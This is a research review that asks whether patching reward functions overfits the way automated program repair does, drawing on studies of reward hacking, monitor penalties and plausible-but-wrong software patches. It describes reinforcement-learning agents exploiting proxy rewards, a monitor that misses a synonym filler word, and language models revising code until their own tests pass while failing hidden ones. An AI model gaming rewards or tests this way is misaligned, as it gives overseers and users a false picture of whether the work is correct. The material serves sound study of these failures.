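# Does Patching a Reward Function Overfit as Automated Program Repair Does?

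## Background: repairing a program and repairing a reward

Automated program repair is a field of software engineering that builds tools to fix faults in programs with little or no human help. In reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. When a trained system misbehaves, engineers often edit the function that computes its reward and train the system again, much as they would edit the code of a faulty program. In both cases they work from a limited set of observed faults, and an edit can fix every one of them and still be wrong. Researchers have studied this problem in program repair for more than a decade. How far their findings apply to rewards depends on how similar the two activities are.

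### How test-based repair works

Automated program repair usually starts with a program known to be faulty and a test suite, which is a finite set of checks that each pair an input with an expected result. In *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (2018), at least one failing test specifies the bug, and the passing tests specify behaviour that the fix must preserve. The repair tool returns a patch, an edit after which every test passes.

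An online shop is supposed to waive its delivery fee on orders of 50 euros or more, but a programmer has written "more than 50" by mistake. The test suite has three tests, which check that the shop charges the fee on an order of 20 euros and waives it on orders of 50 and 80 euros. Only the 50-euro test fails.

A repair tool first looks for where the fault is likely to be. One common sign is a line that runs much more often in failing tests than in passing ones. The tool then tries edits there. *Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022) describes this "generate and validate" method as a short loop that takes a candidate edit from the search space, applies it, runs the tests, and stops at the first candidate that succeeds. In the shop, changing "more than 50" to "50 or more" passes all three tests. So does changing it to "more than 40", which also gives free delivery to an order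 of 45 euros. The loop accepts whichever edit it tries first.

Real search spaces are far too large to try every edit, so GenProg, one of the best-known repair tools, imitates evolution. It keeps a population of program variants, scores each with a fitness function, and carries the high scorers into the next generation. It makes new variants by splicing two old ones together, or by taking a single statement and deleting it, replacing it with a statement from elsewhere in the program, or inserting such a statement after it. Reusing statements this way relies on the plastic surgery hypothesis, that the code a fix needs already exists somewhere in the same codebase. Gao and colleagues cite a cost of 8 US dollars for one real defect. A second family of tools runs the tests to derive a constraint on the new code, then synthesizes code that satisfies it.

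Language models now propose many of the edits. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) classifies 66 systems that use them, from models fine-tuned for repair to agents that choose their own next step. The basic loop of editing and testing remains. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system in which a failing test triggers an agent that searches files, edits code and reruns the test. Once the test passes, the patch goes for review to the engineer whose earlier change broke the test, or to the test's author. Some coding agents also write new tests as they work, which makes it harder to separate the evidence that shaped a patch from the evidence left to judge it.

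Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides if an outcome is right. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) list several in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*: assertions already in the code, new tests written from the requirements, a reference version of the program, or a person who reviews the result. Research benchmarks often have a particularly useful reference, the gold patch, which is the fix the project's developers wrote. Without a gold patch or something similar, passing a test suite shows only that the patch works on the inputs in that suite. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that most patches from many tools of that period failed on other inputs.

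### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

A reinforcement-learning system, or agent, finds itself in some state of its environment, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. One run through the environment is a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

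Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three steps that each earn a reward of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

Because the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, a small reward it can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large one it can collect only once. For example, an agent in a racing game may circle through the same checkpoints for points and never finish the race.

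The true reward scores behaviour exactly as a system's designers intend. Designers usually cannot write it down, so they train on a proxy reward instead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. This can happen whenever the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders.

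A standard example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), in which a policy sets the acceleration of some vehicles on a simulated highway with an on-ramp, and the rest follow a model of human driving. The true reward favours short commutes. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, which seems nearly equivalent. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little, while those with larger networks learned to stay stopped on the ramp.

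An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge and all 20 travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If the two stay stopped and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5. But *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that in this environment the commutes of the people on the ramp lengthen without limit.

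The small and large policies trained on the same reward function. A designer who had looked only at the small policies would have seen cars merging and found nothing to repair. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four environments, and optimizing five of those proxies lowered the true reward.

### How people supply evidence about a reward

If nobody can write down the true reward, people have to convey it indirectly, and the proxy is one piece of evidence about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a designer typically has certain training scenarios in mind and makes sure the reward works in those, so a system should treat the reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made in that context.

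People can also demonstrate a task, push a robot's arm onto a better path, describe what they want in words, or switch the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. Someone who presses the off switch could have done nothing, so pressing it shows that they prefer the robot stopping at that point to it completing its path. The model assumes that people choose approximately well, meaning that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with the reward of the behaviour it stands for.

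The simplest choice is between two behaviours, A and B, and here the assumption gives the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are their returns, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two returns. Suppose the speed proxy gives a return of 3 to a clip in which the car blocks the ramp and 2 to a clip in which it merges. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the blocking clip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the people who watch the clips nearly always choose merging, that prediction is poor, and their choices are evidence that the proxy is faulty.

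The same formula can be used in reverse to infer a reward from people's answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and fitted a neural network so that its predicted probabilities matched their choices as closely as possible. Answers took three to five seconds on average, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that one in ten is a coin toss, which would lower the 0.73 above to about 0.71. The resulting reward is still a proxy, since it comes from a finite number of comparisons by fallible people.

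### Three ways to patch a reward

A reward patch changes a proxy that has produced bad behaviour. In its additive form,

new reward = proxy + g,

where g is a correction that may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. The form rules nothing out. As Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out, the true reward always equals the proxy plus some correction, namely the difference between the two. The difficulty lies in finding g from little evidence. In the ramp example, a correction that takes 4 off the return of the blocking clip leaves it at −1 against 2 for merging, and the model now predicts that people will prefer merging with probability 0.95. That fits the answers, though it leaves open what g should be for a car that creeps along the ramp at walking pace.

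Designers most often patch a reward by hand. They train a policy, watch it, change the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, of whom 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a simple grid world. About 53% wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, and 68% overfitted their reward to the learning algorithm or its settings, which is different from overfitting to observed behaviour. One cause was that experts tended to score how good each action was in each state, even though the algorithm would add those scores up.

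Language models now do some of this editing too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka, a system in which a model writes reward functions as code. Eureka wrote eight candidate rewards for a button-pressing robot task and trained a policy on each. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and had the model revise it using statistics from training. Most such rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Changing a weight is also an additive patch, since raising a term's weight from 2 to 3 is the same as setting g equal to that term.

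A second way is to penalise unwanted behaviour that a monitor flags during training. The monitor may be a person, a program or another model. The correction is g = −λm, where m is the monitor's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. *hacktrace* (2026) applies this to a model that writes code. The proxy is 1 if the code passes the visible tests, and the monitor scores each attempt between 0 and 1 for signs of a shortcut. With λ = 1, a passing solution with a monitor score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.1.

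Such a patch changes the reward only for outputs that the monitor flags. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task in which a model earns 1.0 for naming the colour of a banana and, because of a flaw in the reward, another 0.1 for using a filler word. The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". If the patch subtracted 0.5 from flagged answers, for example, the reward for "A banana is actually yellow" would fall from 1.1 to 0.6, but "A banana is indeed yellow" would still earn 1.1, more than the plain answer.

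The penalty can also spread to situations similar to the flagged one. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, centre each patch on a neural network's representation of a flagged state and let the penalty fade with distance. The penalty has 61% of its full strength one bandwidth from the centre and about 1% at three bandwidths. Before accepting a patch, they run what is very nearly a software regression test. They check the patch against protected states from expert demonstrations, and reject or narrow it if it lowers the reward there.

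The third way is to learn g from preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with g at zero and train a policy on the proxy. They pair its trajectories with those of a known, possibly mediocre reference policy and collect a preference for each pair. They then train g, a neural network, to make the patched reward agree with the preferences, and repeat the cycle with a policy trained on the new reward.

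### Where the two activities match

Most parts of reward repair have a counterpart in program repair, though two of the pairs match poorly. The proxy reward corresponds to the faulty program, a rejected behaviour to the failing test, and g to the edit.

A gold patch is working code that a researcher can run on new inputs and compare with a candidate patch. Its counterpart in reward repair is the true reward, which nobody has outside simulations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could score their repairs because they worked in simulators with a known true reward, which also generated the preferences. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for simulated driving, but had no true reward, so the researchers used something like a test suite instead. They counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions and leaving the track, and described these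 as "unit tests on the behavior".

The second mismatch is in how inputs are chosen. Most users of a program choose inputs without regard to where a patch is weak. If a patch is wrong on one input in a thousand, and users choose more or less at random, they will meet the error about once in a thousand uses. A policy trained on a patched reward produces the situations in which that reward applies, and training pushes it towards those that score highly. Malomgré and Simoens give this as the main difference from ordinary model editing, because the optimizer searches for high reward and can exploit errors in it. If the patch leaves the reward too high in one situation in a thousand, the policy may learn to reach that situation every time. The nearest equivalent in software is a security patch, where an attacker also looks for the case that the patch missed.

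| Program repair | Reward repair | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | Proxy reward | Good |
| Failing test | Behaviour that a person or monitor has rejected | Good |
| Passing tests | Behaviour that the patch should leave alone, such as protected demonstrations | Good |
| Test suite | All the feedback in hand: comparisons, flags, demonstrations | Good |
| Oracle | Human judgment or a monitor's verdict | Fair: people and monitors make errors |
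| Edit to the code | Correction g | Good |
| Running the tests on the patched program | Training a policy on the patched reward and examining what it does | Fair: each check costs a training run |
| Gold patch | True reward | **Poor: a reward has no gold patch** |
| Inputs to the program | Situations that the trained policy brings about | **Poor: an optimizer chooses them** |

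## Plausible and correct patches in program repair

A plausible patch passes every test the repair tool had. A correct patch also does what the developers intend on inputs outside those tests. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. The name comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) points out that developers rarely have a complete formal specification of what a program should do. The tests describe only part of the intended behavior, so somebody has to check by hand whether a patch gets the rest right.

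### One bug, three plausible patches

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, give the example of a student on an introductory programming course who had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. In simplified notation, one draft read:

```
median(a, b, c):
    if a = b or a = c or b < a < c or c < a < b:  return a
    if b = c or a < b < c or c < b < a:  return b
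    if a < c < b:  return c
```

Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the draft handles five. When b is the smallest and a the largest, as in (8, 2, 6), it ends without returning an answer. The researchers gave GenProg the draft and six tests. The draft failed only one test, which expects 1 for the input (2, 0, 1).

The crudest patch adds a line that returns 1 when the input is exactly (2, 0, 1). All six tests then pass, but the function still fails on (8, 2, 6) and every other input whose values are in the same relative order.

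GenProg instead removed "b < a < c" from the first condition and added the line "if b < a: return c" after it. Only one of the six tests has b smaller than a, and in that test c happens to be the median. The patch repairs the missing order but gives wrong answers in two orders that used to work. For example, it returns 8 instead of 6 for (6, 2, 8).

With a different random seed, GenProg added a final line that returns c if none of the earlier conditions holds. This patch is correct for every input, because by that point neither a nor b can be the median.

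The course instructor had also written seven tests of his or her own, which GenProg did not see in these runs.

| Version | Passes, of the 6 tests used for repair | Passes, of the 7 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student's draft | 5 | 6 |
| Special case for (2, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| GenProg: return c if b < a | 6 | 5 |
| GenProg: return c in all remaining cases | 6 | 7 |

The first column does not distinguish the three patches, but one is correct, one does no better than the draft on the other tests, and one does worse.

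### How often plausible patches were wrong

Researchers seldom judged repair tools by correctness before Smith and colleagues published their study, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). Researchers instead counted the bugs for which a tool found a patch that passed the tests. By that measure, GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large open-source C programs.

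In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied each archived patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They did the same for patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that amount to one deletion |
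|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered two of the 105 defects.

Most of the patches were not plausible, and the tools had accepted them only because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, but did not check the image it produced. Of 155 libtiff patches from GenProg, 137 gave wrong output on inputs in the test suite.

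The developers of the programming language PHP had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran that script with the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the test script, and the harness could then record a pass.

Better scripts would have caught those patches, but not the wrong ones among the 110 plausible patches, which did produce the right output on every test input. Nearly all of these removed functionality. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made the failure go away. In libtiff, for example, a faulty check for integer overflow fired wrongly in one test, and no test covered a case where it should fire. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code.

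To see how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. For two of the three defects Kali fixed correctly, the developers' own fix also just deleted an "if" statement. Kali could still help a programmer, because its patches often pointed to the exact lines that needed to change.

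The researchers tried the obvious remedy, a better test suite. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong, and after they added two more tests it produced none. The stronger tests ruled out the wrong patches but did not lead the tool to correct ones.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. GenProg may be unable to build a correct patch for most of these defects from existing statements. Its search also had little guidance, because the fitness function counts the tests that a variant passes, and most of the defects came with a single failing test. A partly repaired variant therefore scores no better than the original program.

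Two members of the team, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had developed rival repair tools. The benchmark was also hard, since by the team's count 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality. But GenProg's developers had chosen the benchmark, and for each incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues have a test case that it fails.

### Tests held back for judging

Smith and colleagues asked the same question with a controlled experiment. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to run every branch of a model solution. The researchers gave a repair tool one suite to build a patch, then scored the patch on the other.

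They ran GenProg and RSRepair on 778 of the programs with the instructor's tests, 20 times at each of four test suite sizes, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. Each tool patched just under 60% of the programs at least once. The median patch from either tool passed every test it was built on and 75% of the held-out tests. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

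Patches built on the instructor's full test suite did better on the held-out tests than patches built on a quarter of it, but suite size explained only a small part of the variation. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches built on KLEE's tests did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on KLEE's.

The median function shows how this can happen. GenProg produced its bad patch using KLEE's test suite for that assignment. Three of the suite's six inputs contain repeated numbers, and the other three cover only half of the possible orders. The instructor's seven tests cover all six orders. KLEE generated its inputs to cover the branches of one particular solution, and a suite can cover every one of those branches while omitting kinds of input that another program gets wrong.

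Two plausible remedies for overfitting did little. GenProg normally trims a patch to the smallest edit that still passes the tests, on the theory that smaller edits can encode fewer special cases. Turning the trimming off made no detectable difference. The researchers also took bugs for which GenProg had found at least three patches, ran all the patched versions and returned the most common answer. Voting did no better than single patches because patches built on the same tests were too similar.

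The students overfitted as well. While they worked, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their code passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final submissions often failed KLEE's tests, and their pass rates did not differ statistically significantly from those of the tools. Overfitting therefore does not require a mechanical search. However, the students were beginners and the programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines.

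### Why a wider search can find fewer correct patches

If GenProg failed because it could not generate the correct patches, a tool that can make more kinds of edit should do better. Long and Rinard tested this in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* with their own tools, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 genuine defects in the same benchmark. They varied the kinds of edit allowed and the number of program statements the tools could edit, from 100 to 2,000. This gave 16 search spaces per defect, and each run was limited to 12 hours.

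For 45 of the 69 defects, no search space contained a correct patch. Where correct patches existed, there was usually only one, and never more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were much more common. Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches in its standard space for the programs other than PHP, and seven of them were correct. For PHP it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, since no other program had more than 773.

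These proportions matter because a tool normally returns the first patch that passes. Suppose a defect has one correct patch and w plausible but wrong ones. A tool that tries them in random order reaches the correct one first with probability 1/(w + 1), which is 1 in 100 when there are 99 wrong patches.

Prophet did much better than chance. Its standard search space contained correct patches for 19 defects, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass the tests was correct. Prophet used information that is not in the tests. It had learned from past human fixes what correct patches tend to look like, and it tried the most promising candidates first. SPR searched the same space using hand-written rules of thumb, and its first passing patch was correct for 11 defects.

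The researchers then widened the search space. Outside PHP, its average size grew from about 46,000 patch templates to about 574,000. The larger space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet repaired fewer than half as many defects as before.

| Prophet's result | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |
| A correct patch passes first | 15 | 6 |
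| A wrong patch passes first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passes within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

A faster computer might let Prophet fix some of the seven defects on which it ran out of time, but not the 11 where a wrong patch passed the tests first and ended the search. Allowing more kinds of edit adds some correct patches but many more wrong ones, and the tests are no better than before at separating them. The same concern arises for a learned reward correction, since a neural network can fit one set of human answers with many different functions.

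### Incomplete fixes and regressions

Tools that derive a patch from constraints, instead of trying edits one by one, also overfit. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study by Le and colleagues in which 73% to 81% of patches overfit. Nopol, a constraint-based tool, repairs conditions in Java programs. In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined how its patches were wrong.

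They divide a program's possible inputs into those the faulty program handles incorrectly and those it handles correctly. An incomplete fix corrects some of the failing inputs but not all of them. A regression breaks at least one input that used to work. A patch can be an incomplete fix and also cause a regression. In the median example, the special case for (2, 0, 1) is an incomplete fix, while "return c if b < a" fixes every failing input but causes a regression.

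Nopol produced patches for 42 of 224 real bugs. Yu and colleagues checked them with thousands of automatically generated tests, using the developers' fixed version of each program to determine the correct results. The tests exposed faults in 26 patches: 13 were incomplete and 19 caused regressions, including six that did both. They then checked the other 16 patches by hand and found that two were correct and 14 had faults that the generated tests had missed.

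Next they tried to prevent the faults by giving Nopol more tests while it worked. No fixed version of the program is available during repair, so EvoSuite, the test generator, runs the faulty program and records its behaviour as the expected result. The new tests protect correct behaviour on inputs the program handles correctly, but a test built from an input that triggers the bug passes only if the bug remains.

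The researchers' method, UnsatGuided, tries to filter out the second kind. It adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each to search for a patch. If Nopol can no longer find a patch in the time allowed, the new test probably contradicts the human-written tests, so UnsatGuided discards it.

A toy function from the paper shows where this works and where it fails. The function should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others. A bug makes it stop adding after 4, so it is wrong on 5, 6 and 7. To fix it, the repair tool looks for a single range of numbers to which the function should add 1.

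Suppose the human-written tests cover 0, 1, 7 and 10. The repair tool may choose the condition "more than 0 and less than 10", which repairs 5, 6 and 7 but breaks 8 and 9. EvoSuite then generates a test for 8. The faulty program handles 8 correctly, so the test's expected output of 7 is correct. The test rules out the bad condition and leads the tool to "more than 0 and less than 8", which is correct.

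Now suppose the human-written tests cover 0, 1, 6 and 8. The tool may choose "more than 0 and less than 7", which leaves 7 unrepaired. A generated test for 7 records the faulty program's answer, 6. The incomplete patch also gives 6, so the method keeps the test, and the test suite then requires the wrong answer for 7. A generated test for 5 would also record a wrong answer, but the method would discard that test because any range that includes 1 and 6 must include 5.

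The filter therefore catches a bad test only where the human-written tests already determine the right answer, but incomplete fixes arise where they do not.

The experiment's results matched this reasoning. Of the 19 patches with regressions, added tests reduced the regressions in 16 and removed them completely in six. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, two improved, two got worse and nine stayed the same. The four changes were largely luck, because a wrong test that survives the filter can push Nopol to a different condition, which may happen to cover more or fewer of the faulty inputs. Overall, one wrong patch became correct, and the two correct patches stayed correct.

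Yu and colleagues argue that the limit applies to any method that takes its expected results from the faulty program, however it filters them. Existing behaviour can show what a patch should leave alone, but a tool needs some other oracle to determine how far a fault extends. The same limit applies when designers check a reward patch against protected demonstrations, as Malomgré and Simoens do. The check can reveal that the patch has damaged good behaviour, but it gives no information about bad behaviour that nobody has flagged.

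### Patches written by language models

A language model can read a bug report in addition to running tests, which gives it information about the intended behaviour that GenProg and Nopol lacked. It has also learned how programmers usually write code. Both kinds of information should help it choose among plausible patches.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how much overfitting remains, using 449 tasks drawn from real issues in open-source Python projects. Bug reports rarely come with a test, so they had the same model write both a patch from the report and a test for it. They then ran the developers' own tests, which the model had not seen.

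With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated tests, and 58 (33.0%) failed the hidden ones.

The researchers also let the models revise patches that had failed the generated test. A model saw the test and the record of its run, changed the code or the test, and tried again up to 15 times. This gave Claude 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. The overall share of overfitting patches rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Claude resolved a net total of only five more issues. One of its eight successful revisions had started from a patch that already passed the hidden tests, and two other patches that had been correct no longer were after revision.

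One revised patch was for Django, a framework for building websites, which was displaying stored data in Python's notation instead of the standard JSON format. The generated test checked one simple value. The model revised its patch to convert values to JSON directly and show an empty placeholder if the conversion failed, and this version passed the test. The hidden tests included a value with no valid JSON form, which the developers wanted Django to display as it was instead of showing a placeholder.

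Hiding the test from the model did not prevent overfitting. When Claude learned only that its patch had failed, along with some details about the code, 13 of the 18 patches that passed the generated test failed the hidden tests. Without those details, 8 of 14 did. A model that keeps revising until a test passes can overfit to the test without reading it, much as the students did.

Language models have still reduced overfitting a great deal. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 were wrong, while roughly four-fifths of Claude's passed the hidden tests. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and a patch can pass a developer's tests without being correct. Ahmed and colleagues also did not separate weak patches from weak generated tests, so some of the failures may come from tests based on a misreading of the bug report. Both language models are old by the standards of late 2026,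 and newer ones may overfit less.

In a final experiment, the researchers showed the models the developers' tests for each issue and let them revise their patches until the tests passed. This removes the problem of a badly written test. Even so, 13 of 223 patches from Claude and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o broke something that had worked before.

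## How software engineers check a patch that passes its tests

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, so someone has to check whether it is correct. Patch-correctness assessment methods automate part of this work. A method can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one, so it has to be evaluated on both kinds. Some methods compare the patch with the developers' own fix, which exists only for bugs that someone has already repaired. Others rely on an assumption about how correct patches behave or what they look like.

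### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* ran test generators on the developers' fixed version of each program and took that version's behaviour as the expected result. It dropped tests whose outcome varied between runs, ran the rest on each candidate patch, and treated any failure as a sign of overfitting. The fixed program is also right on the inputs that triggered the bug, unlike the faulty program that UnsatGuided relied on.

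The researchers collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools and generated about 4.5 million tests. Other researchers had judged 381 of the patches to be overfitting, and the tests exposed 274 of those, or 72%. The tests missed more overfitting patches where they reached less of the code. On Closure, a JavaScript compiler that takes complicated data structures as input, they caught 9 of 37. DiffTGen, an earlier differential tool, caught 143 of the same 381. It compares the values that the two versions of a program compute, so it has nothing to compare when a patch makes the program stop with an error.

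The generated tests also failed 16 of the 257 patches that other researchers had judged correct. Ten of the 16 were actually incorrect, and the researchers who had judged them correct agreed. In two of those ten, a repair tool had inserted the same statement as the developers, but one or two lines too early, outside the "if" block where it belonged. This made the program run out of memory on some inputs, a fault that is hard to notice by reading the code.

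The other six disputes were false alarms. One test set a numerical tolerance to a negative number, which no sensible user would do. Another required the logarithm of 10 factorial to be 15.104412573075516, the value in the developers' lookup table, but the patch calculated 15.104412573075518. Two tests failed because the right error came from a different function. In the last two cases, the developers' fix was imperfect. One of the rejected patches was arguably better, since it reported an invalid value that the developers' code silently ignored.

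A gold patch therefore reflects both what the developers wanted and incidental choices in how they wrote it. The effect is larger in big projects with loosely worded bug reports. Wu and colleagues discuss the results of PatchDiff, a differential-testing method that its creators applied to 877 patches from three coding systems. All the patches had passed the tests used for scoring in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 patches were wrong. PatchDiff's generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the gold patch, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

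PatchDiff's developers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the program's intended behavior on the input in question was unspecified. Between 29% and 95% of the sample is therefore wrong, depending on how many of the undecided patches are.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 118 patches. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* describes a case where three repair tools produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. Arja's team judged it correct, DeepRepair's team judged it overfitting, and jGenProg's team could not tell. After some emails, the last two teams agreed that it was correct.

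Engineers can also use a gold patch to compare general properties of the programs instead of single outputs. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) uses a tool that infers invariants, which are properties that held while a program ran its existing tests. It rejects a patch that breaks an invariant the faulty and gold-patched programs share, or that keeps one only the faulty program has.

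In one example, an optimization routine could loop forever. The developers made it stop once it had converged, while Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, made it stop after one pass. Kali's patch passed the tests but changed an invariant from "the loop counter increases", which held in both the faulty program and the developers' fix, to "the loop counter increases by exactly one". Comparing invariants assumes that properties seen in a few runs hold in general. In a set of 885 patches, 508 of them overfitting, it caught 51% of the overfitting ones. Invalidator, which adds a learned classifier, caught 79%.

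### Checks that do without the developers' fix

A bug that is still open has no gold patch to compare a fix against. One substitute is to generate new tests from the bug report, which assumes that whoever writes them has understood the report. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on SWT-Bench, a benchmark for such tests, that used the tests to filter generated fixes. Of the fixes that passed the filter, 47.8% met the benchmark's standard, but the filter also rejected four-fifths of all the fixes that met it.

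A test can also detect a bug but fail to separate correct patches from wrong ones. On SWEPatchTest, a 2026 benchmark of 619 tasks, the best set-up wrote tests that distinguished the faulty program from the developers' fix on 59% of tasks. The tests for only 9% of tasks also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong patch in a large pool.

**Crashes and memory errors.** Some behaviour, such as crashing, is wrong whatever a program is supposed to do. Opad, a tool for C programs, runs a patched program on many generated inputs and rejects the patch if it introduces a crash or a memory error. It needs no expected outputs, but it cannot detect a patch that only makes the program return a wrong answer. According to Wu and colleagues, Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. But when its developers built it into the repair tool SPR, SPR repaired only one more bug. Rejecting wrong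 patches helps a repair tool only if it can then find a correct one. GenProg also failed to do so when Qi and colleagues gave it stronger tests.

Opad's results also depend on the programming language, since Java prevents most memory errors by design. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) adapted Opad to Java in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*. It rejected none of 110 wrong patches with up to 20 tests per patch, and three with up to 50.

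**Similar execution traces.** Xiong and colleagues' own method, PATCH-SIM, assumes that a correct patch changes little about how the program runs on passing tests and more about how it runs on failing ones. An execution trace is the sequence of statements that a program runs. To compare traces a and b, PATCH-SIM finds their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence obtainable from both by deleting statements, and computes

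distance = 1 − (length of LCS) / (length of the longer trace).

Suppose a passing test runs statements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before a patch and 1, 2, 5 after it. The longest common subsequence has length 3, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test is 0.25 or more. It also rejects a patch if the largest distance for a passing test is at least as big as the average distance for the failing tests.

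The method can use new inputs without knowing their correct outputs. It runs each new input on the faulty program, finds the existing test with the most similar execution trace, and assumes the new input passes or fails as that test does.

One patch in the study made a chart-drawing method return immediately. The patch passed because the tests checked only that drawing caused no error. But a passing test that used to draw a chart now skipped the whole method, and this large change in its execution trace marks the patch as wrong.

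PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. Without generated inputs, it still rejected 54 wrong patches. Xiong and colleagues then ran it on 194 fixes written by developers, and it rejected 16, or about 8%. Ten of those 16 fixes left the program's behavior on passing tests almost unchanged but made it run different statements, for example by calling another function that does the same job. PATCH-SIM had kept all 29 correct patches partly because repair tools of the time made simple edits.

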